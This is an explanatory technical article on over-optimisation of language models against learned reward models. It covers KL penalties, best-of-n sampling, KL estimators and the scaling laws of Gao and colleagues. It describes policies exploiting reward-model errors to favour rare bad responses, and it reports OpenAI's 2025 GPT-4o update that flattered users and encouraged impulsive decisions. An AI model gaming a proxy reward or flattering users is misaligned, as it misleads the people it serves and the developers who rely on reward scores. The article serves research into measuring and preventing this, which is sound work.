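# Over-optimisation of language models against learned rewards, and how predictably they diverge from their base models

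## Learned rewards, base models and the meaning of over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model to raise its score on a learned measure of quality. The score keeps rising, but past some point the actual quality declines. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers use learned measures because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a faithful summary, and having people judge every answer produced in training would cost too much. They collect a limited number of human judgements, train a second model to predict them, and optimise the language model against those predictions.

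### The base model and the reward model

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) sets up the problem this way and calls the model a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. Single responses have tiny probabilities. For example, a response of 24 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about six in a hundred million. In practice, the probability that matters is that of a kind of response, such as answers that flatter the user.

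The base model is the policy from which optimisation starts. It is seldom a model that has only been pretrained. For example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) aimed to improve summaries of Reddit posts, and started from a model already fine-tuned on summaries by the posts' own writers.

The reward model comes from comparisons, because people find it hard to put consistent numbers on responses and easier to say which of two is better. Labellers see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. The reward model, typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, has to turn such choices into scores. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model:

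P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under this formula, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, as Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence*. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. A more serious problem is that the comparisons determine scores only for the kinds of response that labellers saw, and the reward model extrapolates to the rest. The labels are also noisy. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one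 another 73% of the time.

Developers optimise a score called the *proxy reward*. In an experiment, a second score, the *gold reward*, stands for true quality. Human judgement is the obvious choice for the gold reward, but it is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a larger reward model instead. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the gold reward falls as the proxy reward rises. If the proxy reward rises by 1 and the gold reward by 0.3, the proxy exaggerates the gain, but this is not over-optimisation because the gold reward is still rising.

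Gold rewards have faults too. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation task, the optimised model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers liked the summaries very much, but the researchers suspected that some of them were treating copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If those labellers had supplied the gold reward, the optimisation would have looked successful.

### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n

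In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million such episodes per policy. Like Stiennon and colleagues, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which restricts how far each update can move the policy. Each update starts from where the previous one ended, so the changes accumulate.

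Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The extra computation happens each time the model is used instead of during training. The model's parameters do not change, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from the base model's, so best-of-n changes the policy, as training does.

Optimisation of this kind works, at least at first. Human judges preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' optimised 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only on demonstrations, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from the optimised models writing longer summaries, but most of it remained when the researchers controlled for length.

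### The penalised objective and its exact solution

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved from its base model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single response, the log ratio is the natural logarithm of its probability under the optimised policy divided by its probability under the base model. KL(policy, base) is the average log ratio over the policy's own responses, measured in nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. At 2.35 nats, the policy's responses are, on geometric average, about ten times as probable under the policy as under the base model.

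Both OpenAI teams trained against a reward from which they subtracted a multiple of this log-ratio. In expectation the objective is

expected proxy reward − λ × KL(policy, base)

where λ sets the price of movement. Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for the penalty: to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and to keep it near the responses on which the reward model had learned to score. Ziegler and colleagues had a further use for it in their tasks on writing style. Labellers there judged only the style, and the researchers relied on closeness to the base model for coherence.

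This objective has an exact solution. For each response y,

policy(y) = base(y) × exp(proxy(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of base(y) × exp(proxy(y)/λ) over all responses, and makes the probabilities add up to one. Researchers call this an exponential tilt of the base model. The proof, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out in full, is short. Write the proxy reward as λ times the logarithm of exp(proxy/λ), and gather it under the same logarithm as the KL term. For any policy whatever, the objective then becomes

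λ log Z − λ × KL(policy, tilted distribution)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when the policy equals the tilted distribution, which is therefore the unique optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that maximising a penalised reward is the same task as matching a target distribution, and that the base model, the proxy and λ determine that target before training begins. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the target's form to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s, and notes that language-model research largely rediscovered it. Real training only approximates the target, since it runs for finitely many steps on a network that cannot represent every distribution.

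The tilted distribution differs from the base model unless the proxy gives every response to a prompt the same score, because raising the average score requires shifting probability from lower-scoring responses to higher-scoring ones. The size of the shift depends on the scores divided by λ. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ, so values of λ cannot be compared across reward models with different scales.

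Optimisation multiplies a response's probability by exp(proxy/λ)/Z, which depends on that response's base probability only through Z. A response that the base model gives 60% of the time can become at most 1.67 times as frequent, while one that it gives once in a thousand times can become up to a thousand times as frequent. The largest factors therefore go to rare responses with extreme scores, which labellers are also least likely to have compared. The factor is the same whether the score reflects a good answer that the base model seldom gave or an error in the proxy.

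*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect in a stylised model. The base model gives a good output with probability 1 − ε and one of several bad outputs with total probability ε. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for the bad ones; the proxy is 0 for the good output and γ, a positive number, for the bad ones. When ε is small, the proxy is very accurate on samples from the base model, with a mean squared error of ε(1 + γ)². After the tilt, however, the odds of a bad output are ε/(1 − ε) × exp(γ/λ), which become even when λ falls to γ / log((1 − ε)/ε). With γ = 1, that happens at λ = 0.145 if bad outputs are one in a thousand, and at λ = 0.072 if they are one in a million. Rarity is therefore weak protection, since making the bad outputs a thousand times rarer only halves the λ at which they become as likely as the good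 one.

Zhao shows that rearranging this solution for the reward gives λ × log(policy/base) plus a constant for each prompt, and the constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this to fit a policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO still has a proxy reward, which is implicit in the policy's own probabilities.

### A worked example with four responses

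Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, of which B is the best. The reward model somewhat overrates C and gives its top score to D, a rare, bad response. The last four columns show each response's probability under the base model and under the exact solution for three values of λ.

| Response | Proxy | Gold | Base | λ = 2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.457 | 0.314 | 0.077 |
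| B | 1 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.377 | 0.426 | 0.285 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.160 | 0.232 | 0.255 |
| D | 4 | −3 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.383 |

For example, D's entry at λ = 0.5 starts with its base probability of 0.001, multiplied by exp(8), or 2,981, to give 2.98. Dividing that by 7.79, the sum of all four products, gives 0.383. The averages are as follows.

| | Base | λ = 2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
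|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy reward | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 2.20 |
| Mean gold reward | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.46 | −0.74 |
| KL from base (nats) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 2.35 |

At first the policy improves, mainly because probability moves from A to B. The gold reward peaks at about 0.47 near λ = 1.2, so λ = 1 is already slightly past the best point, although its averages show no obvious problem. By λ = 0.5 the mean proxy reward has more than doubled again, and the policy is much worse than the base model. As λ approaches zero, all the probability moves to D, which gives a proxy reward of 4, a gold reward of −3 and a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

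D alone accounts for the collapse. Without it, the mean gold reward at λ = 0.5 would be 0.67. Yet someone who read a hundred responses from the base model before training would have a 90% chance of not seeing D.

In general, the mean gold reward changes with 1/λ at a rate equal to the covariance of the proxy and gold rewards under the current policy. In the example, this covariance is 0.21 at the base model and −0.15 at λ = 1, so the mean gold reward rises at first and later falls. The two rewards agree well enough among the responses the base model usually gives, but disagree among those the optimised policy gives. Validating the reward model on base-model responses doesn't measure this disagreement.

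With best-of-n on the same four responses, the mean gold reward also rises and then falls, from a peak of 0.70 at n = 5 to 0.17 at n = 100 and −1.71 at n = 1,000. The peak is higher than under the tilt because best-of-n uses only the order of the proxy rewards, so D's proxy reward of 4 makes it no more likely to be chosen than a reward of 1.6 would.

### Distance, quality and behaviour

How predictable such an optimisation is depends on which outcome one wants to predict. Calculating the KL row of the table required only the base probabilities, the proxy rewards and λ, not the gold reward. In principle, then, one can predict how far a policy will move from the base model without knowing anything about true quality.

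Mean proxy reward and KL divergence from the base model do not determine quality. If D's gold reward were +3 instead of −3, every probability, mean proxy reward and KL value in the example would stay the same, but the mean gold reward at λ = 0.5 would be 1.56 instead of −0.74. Forecasting quality therefore requires information about the gold reward of the responses the policy is moving towards, and the base model produces few of those responses.

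Even a correct forecast of average quality would leave open what the policy will do. Later models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, for example, began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Investigators traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal scored outputs with creature words above outputs without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", but the words also spread to responses outside it. The developers knew that they were rewarding playfulness, but they could not have predicted this habit from any figure for distance or average quality.

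A more serious case came a year earlier. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes this to several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that together weakened the signal that had held sycophancy in check. OpenAI published no KL values or gold-reward curves for either episode, so neither is a measured case of over-optimisation in the strict sense. But the evaluations before the GPT-4o update launched, none of which tracked sycophancy, had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off.

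## How to measure the distance from the base model

The four-response example was small enough to sum over every response. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so developers estimate the KL divergence from samples:

1. Choose a set of prompts and draw responses to them from the optimised model.
2. Run each response through both models, and add up the log-probabilities that each model gives to its tokens.
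3. Subtract the base model's total from the optimised model's total. This gives the log-ratio for that response.
4. Average the log-ratios over all responses and prompts.

The responses must come from the optimised model, because KL(policy, base) is an average over that model's responses. The same calculation on the base model's responses estimates −KL(base, policy), which is never positive. A small sample can also give a negative average by chance, because a single log-ratio can have either sign. But if the average stays below zero as the sample grows, there is a mistake in the calculation.

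### Tokens and whole responses

A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. The divergence splits up in the same way, by a chain rule that Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, write out:

KL(policy, base) = Σ over positions t of the average of KL(policy's next-token distribution, base model's next-token distribution)

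The sequence-level KL between the optimised policy and the base model is the sum of the per-token KLs, where the KL at each position is averaged over the texts that the policy itself has written up to that point. Comparing the two models on human-written text gives a different quantity, which leaves out any divergence on texts that only the optimised policy would write.

Some people report the distance from the base model as a sum over tokens, and others report it as an average per token. An average of 0.02 nats per token seems negligible, but over 500 tokens it adds up to 10 nats.

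### Estimators and their errors

The plain log-ratio is unbiased but noisy. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, calls it k1 and compares it with two alternatives. Here r is the base model's probability for a sample divided by the policy's. The table gives each estimator's bias and single-sample standard deviation, both as multiples of the true KL, for two pairs of normal distributions.

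| Estimator | Formula | Bias at KL 0.005 | Std. dev. at KL 0.005 | Bias at KL 0.5 | Std. dev. at KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | (log r)²/2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | r − 1 − log r | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

k3 is k1 with r − 1 added. The average of r over the policy's responses is the sum of the base model's probabilities, which is 1, so the addition leaves the average unchanged. It tends to be high when k1 is low, which cancels much of the noise. And since log r never exceeds r − 1, k3 is never negative. At a true KL of 0.005, bringing the standard error down to 10% of the true value takes 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. At 0.5 the advantage has nearly gone: 400 samples against about 290.

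For whole responses from a heavily optimised model, k3 can be much worse than k1. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, took a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews, optimised it towards positive reviews with DPO, and drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, k1 averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54.

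k3 is unreliable here because r varies so much between samples. Negative reviews were common under the base model and rare under the optimised one, so r is enormous for the few that are sampled. For most other samples r is close to zero, and k3 is about k1 − 1. The average is therefore accurate only if the sample includes enough negative reviews, and without them it is about one nat too low. Applying k3 to each token and adding up the results should make such extreme ratios less common.

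A better method calculates the exact KL at every position from the full next-token distributions that both models already compute, instead of relying on the one token that the policy drew. Amini and colleagues prove that the sum of these exact values is an unbiased estimate, never has a higher variance than k1 and cannot be negative. In their test it cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, so about half as many responses give the same precision. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, used it to train an 11-billion-parameter Norwegian model and describe the extra computation as negligible. The method needs the full distributions from both models, so logs of only the sampled tokens' probabilities aren't enough.

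### When the estimate becomes a penalty

A run can log an accurate KL value and still fail to penalise KL. Training needs the gradient of the KL, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce the KL fastest. Differentiating an estimate of the KL does not in general produce that gradient, because the parameters also determine which responses the model samples. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this mistake in a number of open-source projects and papers. The derivative of k1 on a sampled response is the derivative of log policy(y), which averages to zero over the policy's own responses because their probabilities always add up to one. Putting k1 directly into the training loss therefore adds noise but does not, on average, penalise KL.

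In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the consequences by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with penalty coefficients from 0.05 to 1. They either subtracted the estimate from the reward, as the early OpenAI teams did, or added it to the loss, as in GRPO, an algorithm many developers use to train reasoning models.

- k1 in the reward has the correct gradient, and training was stable.
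- k1 in the loss made training unstable at several coefficients.
- k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient.
- k3 in the loss, the usual choice with GRPO, was stable. However, its gradient is that of a per-token KL in the opposite direction, KL(base, policy).

Of the two stable options, putting k1 in the reward gave better models. At a coefficient of 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the advantages were 16% and 4%. The same coefficient can therefore produce the correct penalty, a different one or none.

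### The two directions of KL

The reverse KL, KL(policy, base), weights each response by how often the policy gives it, and is large when the policy often gives responses that the base model rarely gives. The forward KL, KL(base, policy), weights each response by how often the base model gives it, and is large when the policy has nearly stopped giving responses that the base model often gives.

In the four-response example at λ = 0.5, the reverse KL is 2.35 nats. D, the rare bad response whose probability had risen to 38%, contributes 2.28 nats of that. The forward KL is 1.15 nats and comes mainly from the fall in A's probability from 60% to 8%. D contributes only −0.006 nats to the forward KL, so someone who monitored only that measure would see little sign of the response that ruined the policy.

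The reverse KL has the opposite weakness, because it can stay small even when the policy loses much of the base model's variety. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyses a policy that keeps drawing from the base model until a response reaches some threshold of reward. If a fraction w of the base model's responses reach it, the reverse KL is log(1/w). This is only 0.69 nats when the policy discards half of the base model's responses, and 2.3 nats when it discards 90%. The forward KL is infinite in both cases, since the policy gives zero probability to responses that the base model produces.

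The same asymmetry matters when statisticians fit a simple distribution to a complicated one. According to machine-learning course notes from the University of Edinburgh, minimising the KL averaged over the fitted distribution encourages the fit to concentrate, while averaging over the target can place the fit between two peaks, on implausible values.

### The formula for best-of-n

For best-of-n there is a formula that requires no log-probabilities. Suppose that no two responses have the same proxy reward, and let u be the fraction of the base model's responses that score below a given one. For responses from the base model, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, it has the density n × u^(n−1), so the log-ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u under that density is −1/n, which gives

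KL(best-of-n, base) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

The derivation treats u as continuous, as if the same response could never come up twice, but researchers used the formula for years as an exact result. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound when the model has a finite number of possible responses. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely responses. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but best-of-n can at most return the better response every time, which gives a KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats. In the four-response example, the formula gives 0.81 nats for n = 5, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, while the true values are 0.69, 2.44 and 4.56.

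A rough test of the formula is to multiply n by the base model's probability for the response that best-of-n returns. The formula is accurate if the product is far below 1, and can be much too high if the product is far above 1. Long, open-ended answers usually have a small product. For the earlier 24-token response, which had a probability of six in a hundred million, it is only 0.004 at n = 60,000. The formula is often inaccurate for short factual answers. When Beirami and colleagues tried the prompt "What is the capital of France?" on Gemma 9B, it was already noticeably too high at n of about 20.

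For such prompts they propose a corrected estimate. Let ε be the base model's probability for the returned response, and let s = 1 − (1 − ε)^n, the chance that n draws include that response at least once. The estimate is the average, over returned responses, of

s × log(s/ε) + (1 − s) × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n]

The estimate never exceeds the simple formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is never below the true KL. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of numerical trials. The estimate can vary widely when a rare top-scoring response appears in only some batches of n.

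Gao and colleagues used the simple formula for their best-of-n results, so their KL values for that method are, strictly, upper bounds.

### How much behaviour can change at a given KL

A KL figure limits how common a rare behaviour can become, though usually not by much. Sort all responses to a prompt into those that show the behaviour and those that don't. Grouping responses in this way cannot increase a KL divergence, so if the behaviour has probability p under the base model and q under the policy,

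q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(policy, base)

Solving for q gives the highest probability that any policy at that KL can give to the behaviour. Best-of-n can give it a probability of at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, and reaches that limit if the behaviour always gets the top proxy reward. The table compares the two limits at the same nominal KL.

| n | Nominal KL (nats) | p = 1 in 1,000: any policy | p = 1 in 1,000: best-of-n | p = 1 in a million: any policy | p = 1 in a million: best-of-n |
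|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.001 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

At 10 nats, a response that the base model gives once in a million times can become the policy's usual answer. Best-of-n at the same nominal KL gives it at most 6% of the time, because it can multiply a response's probability by at most n. The exact solution of the penalised objective reaches the limits for "any policy" whenever the proxy gives one score to the behaviour and a single lower score to everything else, so reaching them doesn't require a contrived policy.

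Two models with the same KL from the base model can therefore differ in how much their behaviour has changed. A small KL also guarantees little about rare behaviours. To be certain, from the KL alone, that a behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model stays below one in a thousand, a developer would have to keep the divergence under 0.006 nats, whereas even best-of-2 sampling has a nominal KL of 0.19 nats.

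A trivial change can also produce a large KL. If the policy opens every answer with a greeting that the base model used once in a thousand times, the greeting alone adds 6.9 nats. Gao and colleagues make both points and advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, partly because reinforcement learning reached a far larger KL than best-of-n for the same gain.

The methods do agree under some idealised conditions. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, consider responses in which each step depends only on the step before, and the total reward is a sum of rewards for adjacent pairs of steps. They let n grow exponentially with response length, and compare best-of-n with the policy that has the highest expected reward within the corresponding KL limit. As responses get longer, the KL between the two distributions,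 divided by length, goes to zero. This is a weak form of agreement, because the total KL can still grow as long as it grows more slowly than the length. Also, the score from a reward model that judges a whole answer need not be a sum over adjacent pairs of steps.

### How KL grows during training

In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty, the KL from the base model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If a run following this pattern reaches 2 nats after 1,000 steps, it will be near 8 nats after 2,000 and 18 after 3,000. The KL of best-of-n grows far more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of n.

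The shape of KL near the base model partly explains why it can grow quadratically during training. KL is zero at the base model and cannot be negative, so for small changes it is roughly quadratic in the size of the change. Entesari and colleagues derive this for changes to a model's last hidden layer, where the per-token KL is half the variance of the resulting changes in the tokens' raw scores, plus smaller terms. If successive updates push the model in the same direction, the total change grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the KL grows with the square of that number. Updates in random directions would partly cancel out, so the KL would grow only in proportion to the number of steps. Quadratic growth therefore suggests that the updates are adding up. But the approximation holds only for small changes, so it doesn't guarantee that quadratic growth will continue through a long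 run.

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3-series models and mostly default PPO settings, and they warn that trends may differ under other settings. PPO's limit on each update slows the growth in distance from the base model. A KL penalty should eventually level it off, as the policy approaches its target, which is the base model's distribution reweighted towards higher reward.

Noise in the KL penalty also affects training. Amini and colleagues repeated a reinforcement-learning run on GPT-2 five times with each of two estimators of the KL gradient. Reward and KL varied considerably between runs with the plain log-ratio, and much less with the exact per-token method. For a new model or algorithm, it is safer to fit the slope of log KL against log step count than to assume a slope of 2.

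### What to report with a KL figure

A reported KL divergence first needs a direction and a unit. The unit includes whether the figure is per response or per token, and whether it is in nats or bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The estimator and its standard error should be reported too.

The prompts matter because the figure is an average over them. A mean of 1 nat over 1,000 prompts could be 1 nat on every prompt, or 100 nats on ten of them and nothing on the rest. Reporting the spread across prompts, or at least the highest values, would distinguish the two cases.

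Readers can use the mean response length to convert between per-token and sequence-level KL. If a policy learns to write answers twice as long at the same per-token KL, its sequence-level KL doubles. The length limit shows whether the measurement cut responses short, which can only lower the sequence-level KL because no term in the chain rule is negative.

Temperature, the setting that sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities before sampling, changes both distributions and therefore the KL divergence between them. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The KL is 0.09 nats at a temperature of 1 and 0.19 nats at a temperature of 0.5. If the log-probabilities are computed at a different temperature from the one used for sampling, the result is not the KL divergence at either temperature.

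Finally, the report should name the exact base model. Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy during training, which Shah and colleagues mention as a way to narrow the performance gap between runs with and without a KL penalty. Each replacement resets the logged KL to zero, but the policy remains just as far from the original base model.

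## How to trace true quality as optimisation increases

To trace true quality throughout optimisation, a researcher needs gold rewards at many points. Quality differs little between neighbouring points, so human judges would have to make many comparisons at each one. Gao and colleagues instead used their gold reward model both to label the proxies' training data and to grade the optimised responses. Anyone with one large and several small reward models can repeat the experiment.

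### The procedure

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3-series models and the prompts of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, which cover a broad range of written instructions. The experiment had six steps:

1. Choose the gold model. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project.
2. Prepare the base model. They fine-tuned a 1.2-billion-parameter model on human-written demonstrations, in two passes through the data.
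3. Create synthetic comparisons. The model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the response with the higher gold reward counted as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons and held back 10% for testing the proxies.
4. Train the proxies on the other 90,000. These ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
5. Optimise the base model against each proxy, with best-of-n and separately with PPO. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in a separate test of the penalty itself.
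6. Score the responses from each stage with both the proxy and the gold model, and plot the mean scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base model.

The proxies were trained on noiseless labels that recorded only which response the gold model preferred. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing each label at random according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier. Noiseless labels are the same for a narrow preference as for an overwhelming one, so the proxies' score gaps no longer give the right Bradley–Terry probabilities. The researchers corrected this after the experiments by multiplying each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen to match the gold model's confidence on validation data. They also shifted all scores so that the base model averaged zero, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. A gold reward of 0.5 in their plots therefore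 means half a standard deviation above the base model's average. None of these changes alters the order of the proxy scores, so they cannot affect which response best-of-n selects.

A small replication may miss the decline in true quality. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a replication with open models in which the decline under best-of-n was hard to observe at the values of n the researchers could run, so they used 25% label noise to make it visible. A gold curve that never turns down may only mean that the optimisation stopped too early.

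### One pool of responses for every n

Measuring best-of-n directly is wasteful. A single trial at n = 1,000 takes 1,000 responses, uses the gold reward of only one, and gives no information about other values of n. Gao and colleagues used a better estimator from *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answers questions by searching the web. It works as follows for each prompt:

1. Draw a pool of N responses, where N is at least the largest n of interest.
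2. Sort them by proxy reward, from the lowest (i = 1) to the highest (i = N).
3. For each n, take a weighted average of the gold rewards, in which the response at rank i has the weight C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n). Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

The weight is the probability that response i has the highest proxy reward in a random group of n responses from the pool. The denominator is the number of such groups, and the numerator is the number in which the other n − 1 responses rank below i.

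For example, with N = 4 and n = 2 there are six pairs, and the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If the gold rewards, ordered from lowest to highest proxy reward, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and −0.4, the estimate for best-of-2 is 0.18. The same four responses give 0.30 for n = 1, −0.08 for n = 3 and −0.40 for n = 4.

The estimate is unbiased for every n up to N. It becomes less precise as n approaches N, because the weight concentrates on a few top responses, and at n = N on just one. A precise estimate at the right-hand end of a best-of-n curve therefore requires a larger pool or more prompts.

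The WebGPT researchers had no gold model, so they used a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the human comparisons. Up to n = 64, its scores predicted human preference well. The researchers expected the predictions to become too optimistic at large enough n, because selection would then exploit the second model's errors too.

### The two fitted laws

Let R be the gain in mean gold reward over the base model. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found

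R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to data, and they differ between the two methods and between proxies. A simple way to check either law is to plot R/d, the measured gain divided by d. R/d falls in a straight line against d under the best-of-n law, and against log d under the reinforcement-learning law. In both cases the slope is −β and the intercept is α.

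The peaks follow from setting the slope of R to zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/2β, with height R = α²/4β

A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the peak's location. For reinforcement learning the slope of R is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with height R = βd

The height is so simple because log d equals α/β − 1 at the peak, which leaves just β inside the brackets.

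Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, values chosen for convenience rather than fitted to data. The peak is then at d = 2, or a KL of 4 nats, and its height is 1.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
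| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes early, and best-of-10 achieves 83% of the maximum gain. The curve is nearly flat around the peak, so n = 1,000 loses only 5% of that gain, although it takes seven times as many responses as the best n. The gain falls to zero at 16 nats, which best-of-n would reach only when n is about 24 million.

The coefficients determine where the peak is and how high it is, but not the shape of the curve. If x is the distance divided by the distance at the peak, the gain as a fraction of the peak gain is

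- x(2 − x) for best-of-n
- x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning

On average, stopping somewhat late loses little of the peak gain. A policy at twice the peak's KL (x = 1.41) keeps 83% of that gain under the best-of-n law and 92% under the reinforcement-learning law. The gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

The KL at which true quality peaks under reinforcement learning is hard to estimate precisely, because it depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats and has a height of 1.36. Lowering β by 20%, to 0.4, moves the peak to 20.1 nats and raises its height to 1.79. This multiplies the KL at the peak by 2.7 but increases the height by only about a third.

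The reinforcement-learning law cannot be right very close to the base model. Its −log d term makes the curve's slope infinite at d = 0. For small changes to the policy, however, the KL is about half the mean squared relative change in the responses' probabilities, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain to about √2 × d when the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the law exceeds this limit when the KL is below about 0.2 nats.

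Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the logarithmic formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they tried two alternatives. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite but extrapolated substantially worse. A power law, d(α − βd^γ), needs a third constant, and the best fits had a small γ, which makes it almost the same as the logarithmic formula. They kept the logarithm because it worked over the rest of the curve, but it is unsuitable for forecasting the first gains of a run.

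### What the laws predicted in advance

A formula with two adjustable constants can fit many curves after the fact. Predicting new data is a stronger test. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curve fitted to the earlier data accurately predicted the new gold rewards.

This range matters in practice because, according to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation had typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. The test used 60 times as many responses but extended d only from 2.4 to 3.2, so it supports only moderate extrapolation in d.

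The KL values for best-of-n are also only upper bounds, as Beirami and colleagues showed. The law still forecasts gold reward as a function of n, but its coefficients were fitted using these bounds and would change with the true KL.

The evidence for the reinforcement-learning law is weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted it to the early part of each run and compared the extrapolation with the rest. But they had already seen such runs when they chose the formula, and they chose it partly because it extrapolated well.

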